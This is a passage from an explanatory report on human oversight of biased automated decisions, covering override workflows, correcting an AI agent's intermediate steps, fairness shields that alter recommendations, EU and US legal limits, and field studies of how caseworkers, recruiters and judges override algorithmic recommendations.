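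Requiring approval also slows an urgent response. LaunchDarkly's *Approvals* feature blocks a change until at least one person with the right permission has approved it. If a reviewer notices a problem at half past five, there may be no colleague left to approve a change before the letters go out at six. The lender could let one person place an emergency hold on a class of refusals, since a hold only delays decisions, and require a second person's approval for anything that alters outcomes.

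Before saving a rule, the reviewer should see whom it would have affected on a recent day. For the rule about several part-time jobs, the preview would show 64 refusals, most of them from group B. If she is disabling postcode, the preview should count the people who would move from refusal to approval and from approval to refusal, and let her open some of their files. A preview based on one day can mislead if the next day's applicants are different.

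Old rules can also cause problems. LaunchDarkly's *Flag lifecycle management* recommends recording each flag's purpose, the person or team responsible, the expected removal date and effects on other flags. Hodgson advises keeping the number of flags low, because each one adds combinations that may need testing. He warns that badly managed flags contributed to a $460 million loss at the trading firm Knight Capital.

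Two people can also make conflicting changes. Suppose one reviewer schedules a rule for Monday that sends people with several jobs to the fallback, and on Friday another reviewer deletes the category "several jobs". LaunchDarkly warns the second reviewer about the conflict but lets her save the deletion anyway. It then emails the first reviewer, whose rule does not take effect. If he misses the email, he may spend Monday believing that the fallback is protecting those applicants.

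Two reviewers can also overwrite each other's decisions on a single file. If both open the same refusal, one might approve the loan and the other, unaware of the approval, might confirm the refusal two minutes later. Software that keeps only the latest entry would erase the first decision. The system should instead reject the second entry and show that reviewer what her colleague decided and why. The lender also needs an order of priority, so that a new rule for a whole class of applicants can't overwrite a reviewer's earlier decision about one person.

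### What the reviewer should see

A right to override is of little use if the interface doesn't help people judge the case. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a system that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers could change a person's category, but the EDPS says that the way the system presented its results made it hard to tell whether they fitted the individual, and that advisers had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines.

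*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which 12 people with grading experience were asked what would help them. They worked in four groups, two from computer science and two from psychology. Each participant had twenty minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading every answer, found this inefficient and then looked for answers that mattered more. The groups later designed their own screens on paper.

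All four groups wanted to sort or filter the answers. Some of their designs showed the AI's confidence, highlighted the parts of an answer that led to its grade, or set aside students just below the pass mark. One participant focused on preventing students from failing because of an AI error, and had a better experience than the rest of the group. Another found it efficient to check answers with full marks, but felt bad about taking points away.

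Two groups left out the "accept" button for individual answers because it encouraged people to regrade everything. One of them also separated finding errors from fixing them. This makes sense when the job is to look for problems across many cases. But if the lender's screen had no such button, its records would look the same whether a reviewer had read a refusal and agreed with it or had never opened it. The software could avoid this by marking a file as checked without asking her to approve it.

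Sorting grades by the AI's confidence can miss bias, because a biased model can be very confident. One participant wanted to start with the grades the AI was least sure about, which could leave confident but biased grades until last.

The workshop participants also wanted to see the effect of their changes. A live display of the gap between groups A and B would be risky, because reviewers might choose overrides to close the gap instead of judging each applicant. A more useful display would show what will happen to the applicant after the change, how much of the hold window remains and why the software flagged the case.

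The workshops show what 12 people wanted, but they did not test whether the screens helped anyone catch more errors. The lender could test this during normal work by inserting invented refusals among the real ones, as long as the software never sent out letters for the invented ones. The EDPS describes similar software in airport security, which inserts images of fictional threats among real X-rays at unpredictable times and immediately tells the operator whether she caught them.

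### Decisions due in seconds

An emergency dispatch system may have to rank a call within seconds, which rules out a six-minute check. Suppose a centre receives 100 calls an hour, the software flags ten for possible bias, and a supervisor needs two minutes to check each one, or twenty minutes in total. After an earthquake, when delay is most dangerous, the centre might receive 400 calls an hour. The 40 flagged calls would need 80 minutes of checking every hour, so her backlog would grow by ten calls an hour.

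Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, studied this kind of overload in a simulated disaster. AI agents, all running on the small language model GPT-4o-mini, decided which patients got scarce hospital beds. Patients came in pairs that were medically identical but differed in one trait, such as nationality or religion, and Arslan counted an outcome as biased if the agents treated the two differently. In one version, separate AI auditors checked the decisions.

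With unlimited capacity, the auditors reviewed every biased outcome and caught 82% of them. When they could review only one case per time step, they reviewed 66% of the biased outcomes and caught 86% of those, so they left cases unreviewed but did not become worse at judging the ones they reviewed. In a further test with the same capacity, they started with refusals and decisions that mentioned a protected trait. This raised the share of biased outcomes they reviewed to 92%. The share of all biased outcomes they caught rose from 56% to 79%, but there were too few cases to rule out chance.

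Human supervisors would probably do worse under the same pressure because, unlike an AI auditor, they get tired and hurried. Arslan had expected the quality of review to fall, based on research on human auditors. Time pressure can make automation bias worse, according to a 2017 study by Cummings that the EDPS cites.

When there is no time to correct individual recommendations, people have to prepare the correction in advance. If the dispatch software underrates the urgency of calls made through an interpreter, the centre could send all such calls straight to a human dispatcher. It could also send an ambulance immediately and let a supervisor recall it, since recalling an ambulance does less harm than sending one too late. This default has limits, because an ambulance on its way to one caller is unavailable to another.

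In military decision support, the safer default depends on the task. Suppose a system marks people in surveillance video as possible threats, and wrongly marks men from one ethnic group more often. If the operator has not confirmed a target in time, the system should do nothing, because nobody can undo a strike. For a system that intercepts incoming missiles, doing nothing may also kill people. The commander could switch off the function that identifies people and keep the one that tracks missiles, but only if the designers had made them separate.

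Operators also need practice using these controls. The EDPS points to the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic system sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. Pilots with too little information and training hesitated or struggled to override it, which contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

### Correcting one step of an AI agent

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps and uses the results of earlier steps in later ones. Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with an agent that

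1. reads the applicant's bank statements,
2. estimates her monthly income,
3. compares the income with the lender's rules,
4. decides on the loan and its terms, and
5. writes the letter.

At step 2, the agent treats two of the applicant's three jobs as temporary and estimates her income at $1,400 instead of $2,600. A reviewer who sees only the final refusal can reverse it, but the loan terms and the letter will still reflect the wrong income. The reviewer should correct the income and have the agent repeat steps 3 to 5. The software therefore has to save each step's result and discard any later results that depended on the wrong one. It should also remove the old estimate from the text the agent reads, or the agent may use it again.

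Repeating the steps can create new problems. A language model may not give the same answer twice, so the reviewer should compare the old and new results. Some actions also can't be repeated or reversed. If the agent has already emailed the applicant's employer to question her income, correcting the estimate won't take back the email. The lender can limit this damage by letting the agent draft such messages but holding them until the review is over.

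Checking every step would catch errors earlier, but at two minutes for each of the five steps, a review would take ten minutes instead of six, and the four reviewers could handle 144 cases a day instead of 240. It would make more sense for reviewers to check the steps that involve a judgement about the applicant, such as the income estimate, and to let software check the arithmetic.

Dividing the steps among several agents does not remove the need for review. In Arslan's simulation, a single agent produced biased outcomes for 6.9% of pairs and a team of nine for 6.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. But the single agent almost never objected to its own decisions, while the separate auditors objected to between 7% and 62% of decisions, depending on the policy they were checking. These objections may be wrong, but they give a human reviewer something to follow up, which the single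 agent rarely did.

A correction may also have to reach other people's cases. If the agent keeps notes and has written that applicants with several jobs have unstable incomes, it may apply this to later applicants. The reviewer would then have to correct both the income estimate and the note, and find every open case in which the agent had used the note. Herrmann puts interventions in connected cases at his most demanding level, because the operator has to anticipate side effects. Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight may not be feasible when many agents interact.

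## Software that corrects biased recommendations automatically

When recommendations arrive faster than people can check them, software can make some of the corrections. The runtime monitors that track approval rates only raise an alarm, but a fairness shield changes individual recommendations to keep the gap between groups within a set limit.

### How a shield decides

In *Fairness Shields*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) place a shield between the AI system and the final decision. For each applicant, the shield receives only the person's group, the system's recommendation and the cost of changing that recommendation, then approves or refuses the application. A deployer can therefore use the shield without knowing how the system works.

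The penalty measures how undesirable it is to change a recommendation. It can be the same for everyone, which keeps the number of changes low. It can also rise with the system's confidence, so that reversing a confident recommendation carries a larger penalty than reversing a borderline one.

The deployer chooses a horizon T, which is the number of decisions after which it measures the gap, and a limit κ on the gap's size. For demographic parity, the shield has to

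minimise the expected total cost of changes

such that |approval rate in A − approval rate in B| ≤ κ after T decisions.

The limit has to hold for every possible sequence of applicants. Methods that make a model fair only on average can't promise this.

Leaving all the corrections to the end would make them harsh. The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) gives the example of a company that needs a balanced team in a country with two official languages. If recruiters follow a model that favours speakers of language A until balance is almost out of reach, they may have to reject many qualified speakers of A. The shield avoids this by calculating backwards from the last decision.

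Let V be the lowest expected cost of the changes still to come. After the last decision,

V = 0 if the gap is at most κ, and V = ∞ if it is larger,

because nothing can repair the gap any more. At every earlier point,

V = Σ p(g, r, c) × min{V_keep, V_reverse + c}.

The sum covers every kind of applicant who might come next, and p is the probability that the next applicant is from group g, with recommendation r and cost c. V_keep and V_reverse are the future costs after the shield keeps or reverses the recommendation, and the shield chooses the option with the lower cost. The deployer has to estimate the probabilities. A poor estimate can make the changes cost more than necessary, but the limit still holds as long as the estimate doesn't rule out any kind of applicant who can appear.

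The software can do this calculation without storing every history because the gap depends only on four counts: the applicants and the approvals in each group. Two histories with the same counts have the same future costs, so the software calculates V once for each set of counts. For 100 decisions there are about 4.6 million sets, and Cano and colleagues needed about one second and 30 megabytes of memory. Storing every history would be impossible. Even with a constant cost, each decision can take eight forms (two groups, two recommendations, two outcomes), so 100 decisions have 8¹⁰⁰ possible histories, a number with 91 digits.

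The computing time and memory required grow with roughly the fourth power of the horizon. A shield covering the lender's full day of 1,000 applications would need about 10,000 times as much of each, or nearly three hours and 300 gigabytes.

### The last of ten decisions

Suppose κ is 0.2 and the horizon is ten decisions. After nine, the lender has approved three of five applicants from group A and one of four from group B. The last applicant is from group B, and the system recommends refusing her.

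| Final decision | Group A | Group B | Gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 40 points | ∞ |
| Approve | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 20 points | c |

Refusing her would break the limit, so the shield approves her at cost c.

A shield running since the first applicant would have avoided this position. If the tenth applicant had come from group A, neither decision would have met the 20-point limit, because refusing him would have left a gap of 25 points and approving him a gap of 42. Suppose the ninth applicant was also from group B and the system recommended refusing her. The shield would have approved her, bringing group B's approvals to two of four. Either decision on any tenth applicant would then have met the limit, so the shield would have let the tenth applicant's refusal stand.

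Often the software can meet the limit whether it keeps or reverses a recommendation, so it chooses the option with the lower expected cost. Suppose the lender has approved three of four applicants from group A and two of four from group B, and the system recommends approving a ninth applicant, from group A. Keeping this recommendation puts the approval rates at 80% for group A and 50% for group B. The tenth decision can still bring the rates within the limit, but only by refusing someone from A or approving someone from B. If the system recommends approval half the time in each group, the software will have to reverse the tenth recommendation half the time. At a cost of 1 per change, the expected cost of keeping the ninth recommendation is 0.5.

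Refusing the ninth applicant would remove the need for a later correction. If that change also has a cost of 1, the shield lets the approval stand. If he is a borderline case and the change has a cost of 0.3, the shield refuses him, although the system would have given him the loan.

### Accuracy under the limit

Cano and colleagues tested their shields on four standard data sets, covering income, reoffending, German credit and bank marketing. They trained five models on each, four of them with methods meant to make models fair, and set bias limits between 5 and 20 points. The horizon was 100 decisions for demographic parity and 75 for equal opportunity, with 30 simulated runs per setting. Models with a shield never broke the limit, while those without one broke it in 44% of cases for demographic parity (an appendix gives 42%) and 65% for equal opportunity.

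The next table shows how much accuracy the ordinary model, trained without a fairness method, loses at a limit of ten points. As in Cano Córdoba, losses are relative to the model's accuracy without a shield. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies and the make-up of each data set.

| Data set and trait | Accuracy without shield | Loss, demographic parity | Loss, equal opportunity | Accuracy left under equal opportunity | Accuracy of refusing everyone |
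|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gender | 85% | 1.9% | 11.7% | 75% | 75% |
| Bank marketing, age | 91% | 8.7% | 3.0% | 89% | 89% |
| Reoffending, race | 65% | 1.0% | 18.9% | 53% | 54% |
| German credit, gender | 76% | 0.5% | 54.4% | 34% | 30% |

For demographic parity, the losses are mostly small except in the bank data, where only 2.6% of people belong to the smaller age group. A run of 100 decisions includes two or three of them, so a single approval raises that group's rate to a third or a half, and the larger group's rate has to be close to it. Loosening the limit to 15 points reduces the loss to 5.6%, and loosening it to 20 reduces the loss to 2.9%.

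The results for equal opportunity are much worse than one would expect from Cano and colleagues' summary, which describes losses as small in most cases. In all four rows, the remaining accuracy is close to what a lender would achieve by refusing everyone, and the shields probably did something very similar. Equal opportunity counts only people who merit approval, and the shield learns who they are after it has decided. If it approves some applicants and refuses others, it may turn out to have refused most of the deserving members of a small group. Refusing everyone removes this risk, because deserving applicants in both groups then have a 0% chance of approval. Cano and colleagues acknowledge that this trivial solution always satisfies the limit.

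A lender couldn't run this version anyway, because the shield needs the correct answer after every decision, including refusals.

Accuracy here means agreement with the answers recorded in the data, which may be biased. As Cano Córdoba points out, a shield that lowers accuracy could therefore be correcting that bias. But a shield that refuses almost everyone is very unlikely to be doing this.

### Shields for continuous use

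The lender could divide its day into ten periods of 100 applications and restart the same shield in each, but periods that are fair on their own can add up to an unfair total. Suppose 10 people from A and 90 from B apply in one period, and the lender approves 10% of each group. In the next period, 90 people from A and 10 from B apply, and the lender approves 90% of each group. The gap in approval rates is zero in both periods, but over the two periods combined, the lender has approved 82 of 100 applicants from A and 18 of 100 from B.

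One remedy is to keep each group's approval rate within a fixed range, such as 50% to 60%, in every period, so that the combined rates stay in that range too. This requires enough people from each group, at least ten per period for a ten-point range, and the shield does not intervene in periods with fewer. Another remedy is to recalculate the shield at the start of each period from the totals so far. This takes more computing while the system runs, but it lets the shield respond to what has already happened.

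Cano and colleagues introduced a gentler design, the energy shield, in 2026. It reverses recommendations at random, and only those that would widen the gap, with a probability that grows as the gap does. One function of the kind they tested is

chance of reversal = 1 − e^(−128 × gap²),

which gives 27% at a gap of five points, 72% at ten and 99% at 20. This avoids abrupt switches between doing nothing and reversing everything. The limit then holds with high probability instead of certainty, but the design adds a promise about the long run: if the system's own approval rates don't change, the gap settles at a predictable value.

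The following table combines results from two sets of tests. The middle columns come from tests of the 2024 designs over ten periods of 50 decisions each. The last two columns are averages over 500 decisions in the 2026 comparison, where the limit was 15 points and the energy shield also had a long-run target of 7.5 points.

| Design | Runs within the limit, demographic parity | Runs within the limit, equal opportunity | Final gap | Recommendations changed |
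|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shield restarted | 96% | 100% | 3.6 points | 23.5 |
| Fixed range for each group | 83% | 56% | – | – |
| Recalculated each period | 100% | 100% | 7.2 points | 5.9 |
| Energy shield | – | – | 2.6 points | 24.7 |

The restarted shield's perfect score for equal opportunity is less impressive given how much accuracy it lost. On the German credit data, with gender as the trait and a ten-point limit, it lost 62% of the model's accuracy, which again left it about as accurate as refusing everyone. The recalculated shield lost 9% on the same data.

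Recalculating also requires far fewer changes, because the shield lets the gap rise to the limit and makes only the necessary corrections. Cano Córdoba compares the end of each period to an examination date. The gap may exceed the limit between those dates, so a lender that measured itself once a quarter could treat one group badly for weeks and still pass. If one group has too few applicants for any shield to guarantee the limit, the recalculated version may also stop intervening until the next period. An operator would need a warning when that happens.

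All of these designs compare two groups. In the earlier example, the lender's whole gap came from women in group B, but a shield could close it by approving 30 more men from that group.

### Who gets the changed decision

In a 2025 overview, Cano and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, software called a shield can enforce any fairness measure with high confidence if the burden of its corrections is ignored. That burden falls on particular applicants, and the shield has no information about which of them the system treated unfairly.

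Suppose the lender sets a limit of five points for the day. The smallest correction is 15 more approvals in group B, which raises its rate to 55%. If the shield picked them at random, only about three would go to people who would repay, much as with random overrides by reviewers. The other 27 reliable applicants the system refused would still get no loan.

Penalizing the shield more for reversing confident recommendations should work better than choosing which ones to reverse at random, since mistakes are more common near the threshold. But it also makes the shield less likely to correct recommendations for people whom bias has pushed far below the threshold, because they look like clear refusals.

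A shield can also turn recommended approvals into refusals. If the lender used the energy shield with the function above, aiming for a gap of zero, the shield would eventually reverse about 7% of the recommendations that widen the gap. Approval rates would settle at about 56% in group A and 53% in group B. Each day, the shield would turn roughly ten refusals in group B into approvals and 29 approvals in group A into refusals. About 25 of those 29 people would have repaid. The lender could make such refusals rarer by setting a much higher cost for withdrawing an approval than for granting one, but the tests with constant costs did not explore this option.

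The order in which applicants arrive also affects who gets a loan. In the ten-decision example, either the ninth or the tenth applicant gets the loan, depending on when the shield started, and nothing in either woman's file explains the difference. Under an energy shield, two people with identical files can get different decisions by chance. Both outcomes conflict with individual fairness, and a reviewer explaining such a refusal could only cite the day's totals.

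### Using the protected trait

A shield can't work without data on each applicant's group. The lender therefore needs legal permission to use this data and to let it change a decision.

European Union data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnic origin and health, but an amendment to the AI Act now makes an exception for correcting bias. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and extends this permission to deployers. Providers must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must also limit re-use, keep the data secure and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's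 *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

A shield fits some of these conditions better than others. Synthetic data can't replace an actual applicant's group, so the lender has a good argument that it needs the real information. The shield stores only four counts, so the lender could delete its record of each applicant's group as soon as it had updated them. But the exception seems to assume a correction that ends at some point, while a shield uses every applicant's group for as long as it runs. Data protection authorities may resist reading the exception broadly enough to allow this. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's two data protection bodies asked for the scope of such processing to be clearly limited.

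A lender allowed to process the data may still not be allowed to act on it. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from treating an applicant less favourably because of race or sex, and a shield that refuses a man from group A because too many others from his group have already received loans appears to do that. For employers, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 is more specific, barring them from adjusting the results of employment tests by race or sex.

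Under European case law, the legality of a preference depends partly on whether it is automatic. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically gave equally qualified women priority for jobs where they were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that required an individual assessment of each male candidate and allowed exceptions. Both cases concerned public employment, so they are only a rough guide to lending. Still, a shield that issues final decisions resembles the rule rejected in *Kalanke*, and the applicants it approves may not even be equally qualified.

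### Filtering recommendations before a person sees them

When experts make the decisions, Cano and colleagues suggest instead using the shield as a "fairness filter" that changes the system's recommendations before the expert sees them. The expert can then read the file and disagree.

The guarantee no longer holds under this arrangement, because it covers only decisions that the shield controls. If the filter changes 15 refusals in group B to approvals and the reviewers reverse 12 of them as unsound, most of the gap returns. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, warn against judging such arrangements by the algorithm's predictions alone. The European experiment with recruiters and bankers supports this warning, since fair recommendations did not remove the participants' preference for Germans.

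A hidden filter would also mislead the reviewer. If her screen shows only "approve", she can't tell whether the model recommended approval or the shield changed a denial to add an approval in group B. The lender could show her both the original recommendation and the change. Better still, it could have reviewers open each changed file during the hold window and look for evidence about the individual, which the shield never receives. At six minutes per file, the 39 daily changes in the energy shield example would take the four reviewers about an hour each.

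Software can correct a language model's biased recommendations by evaluating its reasoning. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025) notes that sampling a model's step-by-step reasoning can raise average accuracy but also amplify unfair bias. The researchers train a second model to score this reasoning for fairness, so that the system can give biased reasoning less weight. This method works on the reasoning behind each decision instead of on group totals. But a language model can be biased by a trait it never mentions in its reasoning, and a score based on the text could miss that bias.

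Even when a shield makes the final decisions, the operator or her employer has to choose the groups, the fairness measure, the limit, the horizon and the costs. Small changes in these settings can matter a great deal. For example, with a limit of ten points measured at the end of the day, the shield could leave the lender's original recommendations unchanged, because the gap between 60% and 50% is just within the limit.

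Operators also have to watch how often the shield corrects the model, because the final approval rates will look acceptable even if the model gets worse. A jump from 15 changes a day to 60 would be a clear reason to investigate. The lender will see that jump only if it records every change.

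## What overrides do to fairness in real use

A fairness shield applies the same rule to everyone, but a person who overrides a recommendation relies on her own judgement, which may also be biased. In the laboratory studies described earlier, people often went along with a biased system. Records from a child welfare hotline, a recruitment agency and the courts show how professionals use overrides in their work.

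### Correcting wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. If the tool predicts a very high risk that a child will be removed from home, it labels the case a mandatory investigation. A worker then needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

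For a time, a software fault made the tool misread some records, often as zeros, and display wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether workers notice a bad recommendation. They studied 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction and compared the scores workers saw with those the tool should have shown.

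Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, so they noticed some of the wrong labels. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of cases if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. These extra investigations seem to have been justified, because the county later provided services in more than half of the investigated cases with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

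De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers heard the call and could open the original records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and people hired later might not do as well. The study shows that workers can catch a data error, but not that they can catch bias built into a model that works as designed, because the study treats the score the same model would have produced without the fault as correct.

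Reviewers can fail to correct even an obvious error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work that had received 5 out of 10. The teachers could work out the fair grade from a list showing which of the five answers were right. For some teachers the fair grade was 8, so the mark was too harsh, and for others it was 2, so the mark was too lenient. The researchers told about half of the teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the mark, and told the rest that an AI had.

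Teachers who saw the harsh mark gave grades averaging 1.39 points away from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had marked the work, and 1.59 points away if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label added 0.30 points, or 22%, to the distance from the fair grade. The label made no significant difference when the mark was lenient.

Goulas and colleagues call the distance from the fair grade a "grading fairness gap", but it measures the error in one student's grade, not differences between groups. They suggest that teachers left the harsh AI mark unchanged because they thought the AI was competent. That explanation is doubtful, because teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both versions, and they gave those ratings after grading. Each teacher also graded only one exercise, and no real student's grade depended on it. Still,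 a loan refusal is a harsh recommendation, so the lender's reviewers might correct fewer mistaken refusals from an AI than from a colleague.

### Group gaps with and without discretion

Workers who catch individual errors may still leave a gap between groups. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined race in Allegheny County. After the county sent the researchers better data, an *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations, comparing the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child the tool rated as high risk.

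| Share of reported children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The comparison slightly favors the workers because more children overall would be investigated under the hypothetical policy, which allows a larger gap. But this can't be the whole explanation, because investigating only the mandatory cases, about a quarter of all the children, would still have left a gap of 11.7 points.

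The workers' decisions were much more equal than the tool's would have been, but only slightly more equal than their own decisions before they had it. Their discretion seems mainly to have stopped the tool from widening an existing gap, although other changes in the county during that time could also have affected the figures.

The workers may have narrowed the racial gap without thinking about race. In a summary of the research by GroupLens (2022), one worker describes checking parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker says a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". If Black parents more often have old convictions, a worker who ignores old convictions will narrow the gap.

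A smaller gap doesn't show that the workers investigated the right children. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than the workers using it (51.0% to 46.5%). With the corrected data, the workers were ahead (50.4% to 48.4%), and Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude that either was more accurate. Accuracy is hard to measure here because the tool predicts events such as a child's removal from home, and an investigation can itself lead to a removal.

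A tool can also make its users' decisions fairer. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. One possible reason is that a low score led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

A study of recruiters also found smaller gender gaps when people made the final choice. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI system suggested 100 candidates. The recruiter could check or skip these suggestions, then search the database by hand and contact the most suitable people. The researchers divided the selection rate for women by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates and 0.70 means women's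 rate was 70% of men's.

| Candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| AI's top suggestions | 0.70 |
| Contacted from among the AI's suggestions | 0.79 |
| Contacted after a manual search, having checked the suggestions | 0.88 |
| Contacted after a manual search, having skipped the suggestions | 0.81 |

Recruiters removed almost a third of the AI's shortfall when they chose among its suggestions. The search screen hid names, photos and gender, which left less room for their own bias. Kaya and Bogers also attribute the improvement to closer attention. Among the suggestions, the ratio was 0.65 for candidates the recruiters saw in the list, 0.74 for those whose details they opened, and 0.79 for those they contacted.

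The ratio for manual searches was higher when recruiters had checked the AI's suggestions first, and Kaya and Bogers conclude that seeing the suggestions made the later search fairer. But recruiters chose the vacancies for which they checked suggestions. The AI's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.71 for those vacancies and 0.70 overall, which implies roughly 0.68 for the rest. The two sets of vacancies therefore probably already differed, which may explain part of the improvement.

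The ratios also compare all the women and men in the database, whether or not they were qualified for a particular job, and Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired. The average also hides differences between occupations. In childcare, where most of the CVs came from women, women's contact rate was 73% of men's. For executives and board members, where most came from men, it was 139%.

In Kentucky, by contrast, discretion widened a gap. Under a state law that took effect in June 2011, judges began receiving a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Before then, judges could see the risk levels but received no recommendation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared these defendants with high-risk defendants, whom the recommendation did not cover, before and after the change.

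Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores were about equally likely to avoid money bail. The recommendation raised that chance by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. If judges had followed the risk levels exactly, Black defendants overall would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

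Albright traces the unequal effect mainly to differences between judges. Judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. A gap can arise this way even if every judge treats both groups alike. Suppose two judges each see 100 low-risk defendants. One sees 90 white and 10 Black defendants and follows the recommendation for 60% of each group. The other sees 50 of each and follows it for 40% of each group. Overall, about 53% of the white defendants avoid money bail, compared with 43% of the Black defendants. A lender could create the same problem by giving each reviewer the files from one neighbourhood, and avoid it by assigning files at random.

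The data cover less than three months before the law, so the starting point is uncertain. The results also don't show which overrides were mistakes, since two people with the same score can pose different risks. These results on race are in the 2024 version of the paper, while the 2025 revision focuses on the recommendation's overall effect.

### Whether the overrides were right

It is hard to tell whether a bail override was right because, as with refused loans, some outcomes are missing. No one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated these missing outcomes for a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where an algorithm recommends whether to release each defendant before trial.

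Their method relies on the fact that judges there receive cases more or less at random. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have detained, so her cases reveal something about how such people behave. Suppose strict judges release 80% of low-scoring defendants, and 10% of those released miss court or are arrested again. Lenient judges release 90%, and the figure is 12%. Extending the line suggests that it would be 14% if judges released everyone with a low score. (These figures are invented.)

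The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, the researchers estimated what would have happened if she had instead released the 70% with the lowest risk scores. This keeps a judge from looking better just because she detains more people.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random ones. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

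The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an audit of override rates alone would not have identified them. The two groups differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

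These estimates depend on extending the line correctly, although Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several other methods. The researchers also measured success only by what defendants did before trial. Arrests depend partly on where the police look, so arrest data can itself be biased, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates. The main finding is about accuracy and doesn't show that the algorithm treated racial groups fairly.

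The lender could use the same kind of comparison. In an earlier example, its reviewers reversed 30 refusals in group B, and 18 of those applicants would repay, far more than if the reviewers had chosen at random. A harder test is to compare them with the 30 refused applicants in group B who had the highest scores. If 15 of those would repay, the reviewers added something the model lacked, but if 21 would, the model's ranking was the better guide. The group totals wouldn't show the difference between the two sets. The lender would have to approve some applicants from both and wait to see how many repay.

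### What separates the cases

| Setting | Information people had | Outcomes that became known | Effect of discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare, Allegheny County | The call and the original records | What investigators found, for investigated families | Corrected some wrong scores and kept the racial gap below the tool's |
| Recruiting, Denmark | Mostly the same CVs as the AI | Candidates' replies, but not who was hired | Narrowed the gender gap |
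| Bail, Kentucky | Case details by phone | Conduct of released defendants | Widened the racial gap |
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city | Personal circumstances missing from the algorithm | Conduct of released defendants | Worse predictions by most judges, better ones by a tenth |
| Grading experiment, Greece | A list of the right answers | None | Left more of a harsh error in place when it came from an AI |

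To improve on the system's recommendations, people need information it lacks or has misread, but having that information is not enough. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city knew things the algorithm did not, and most still made worse predictions. The hotline workers had an easier task in one respect, because they could check the tool's score against the records behind it. A loan reviewer can also check the records when the system has misread an income, but it is much harder to tell from a file whether an applicant's unusual work history makes her a greater risk.

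Judges also have a reason to be harsh, because the only kind of mistake they learn about is releasing somebody who then commits a crime. In the later version of the Kentucky paper, Albright (2025) argues that the recommendation made leniency safer because a judge could share the blame with the legislature. Overriding it took only a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk". The earlier version suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have felt less protected by the recommendation, which would explain why they followed it less.

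The lender's reviewers face the same imbalance. Jobindex's recruiters get somewhat more useful feedback from candidates' replies, but they too hear nothing from people they never contacted. None of these studies tested whether better feedback would have improved the overrides.

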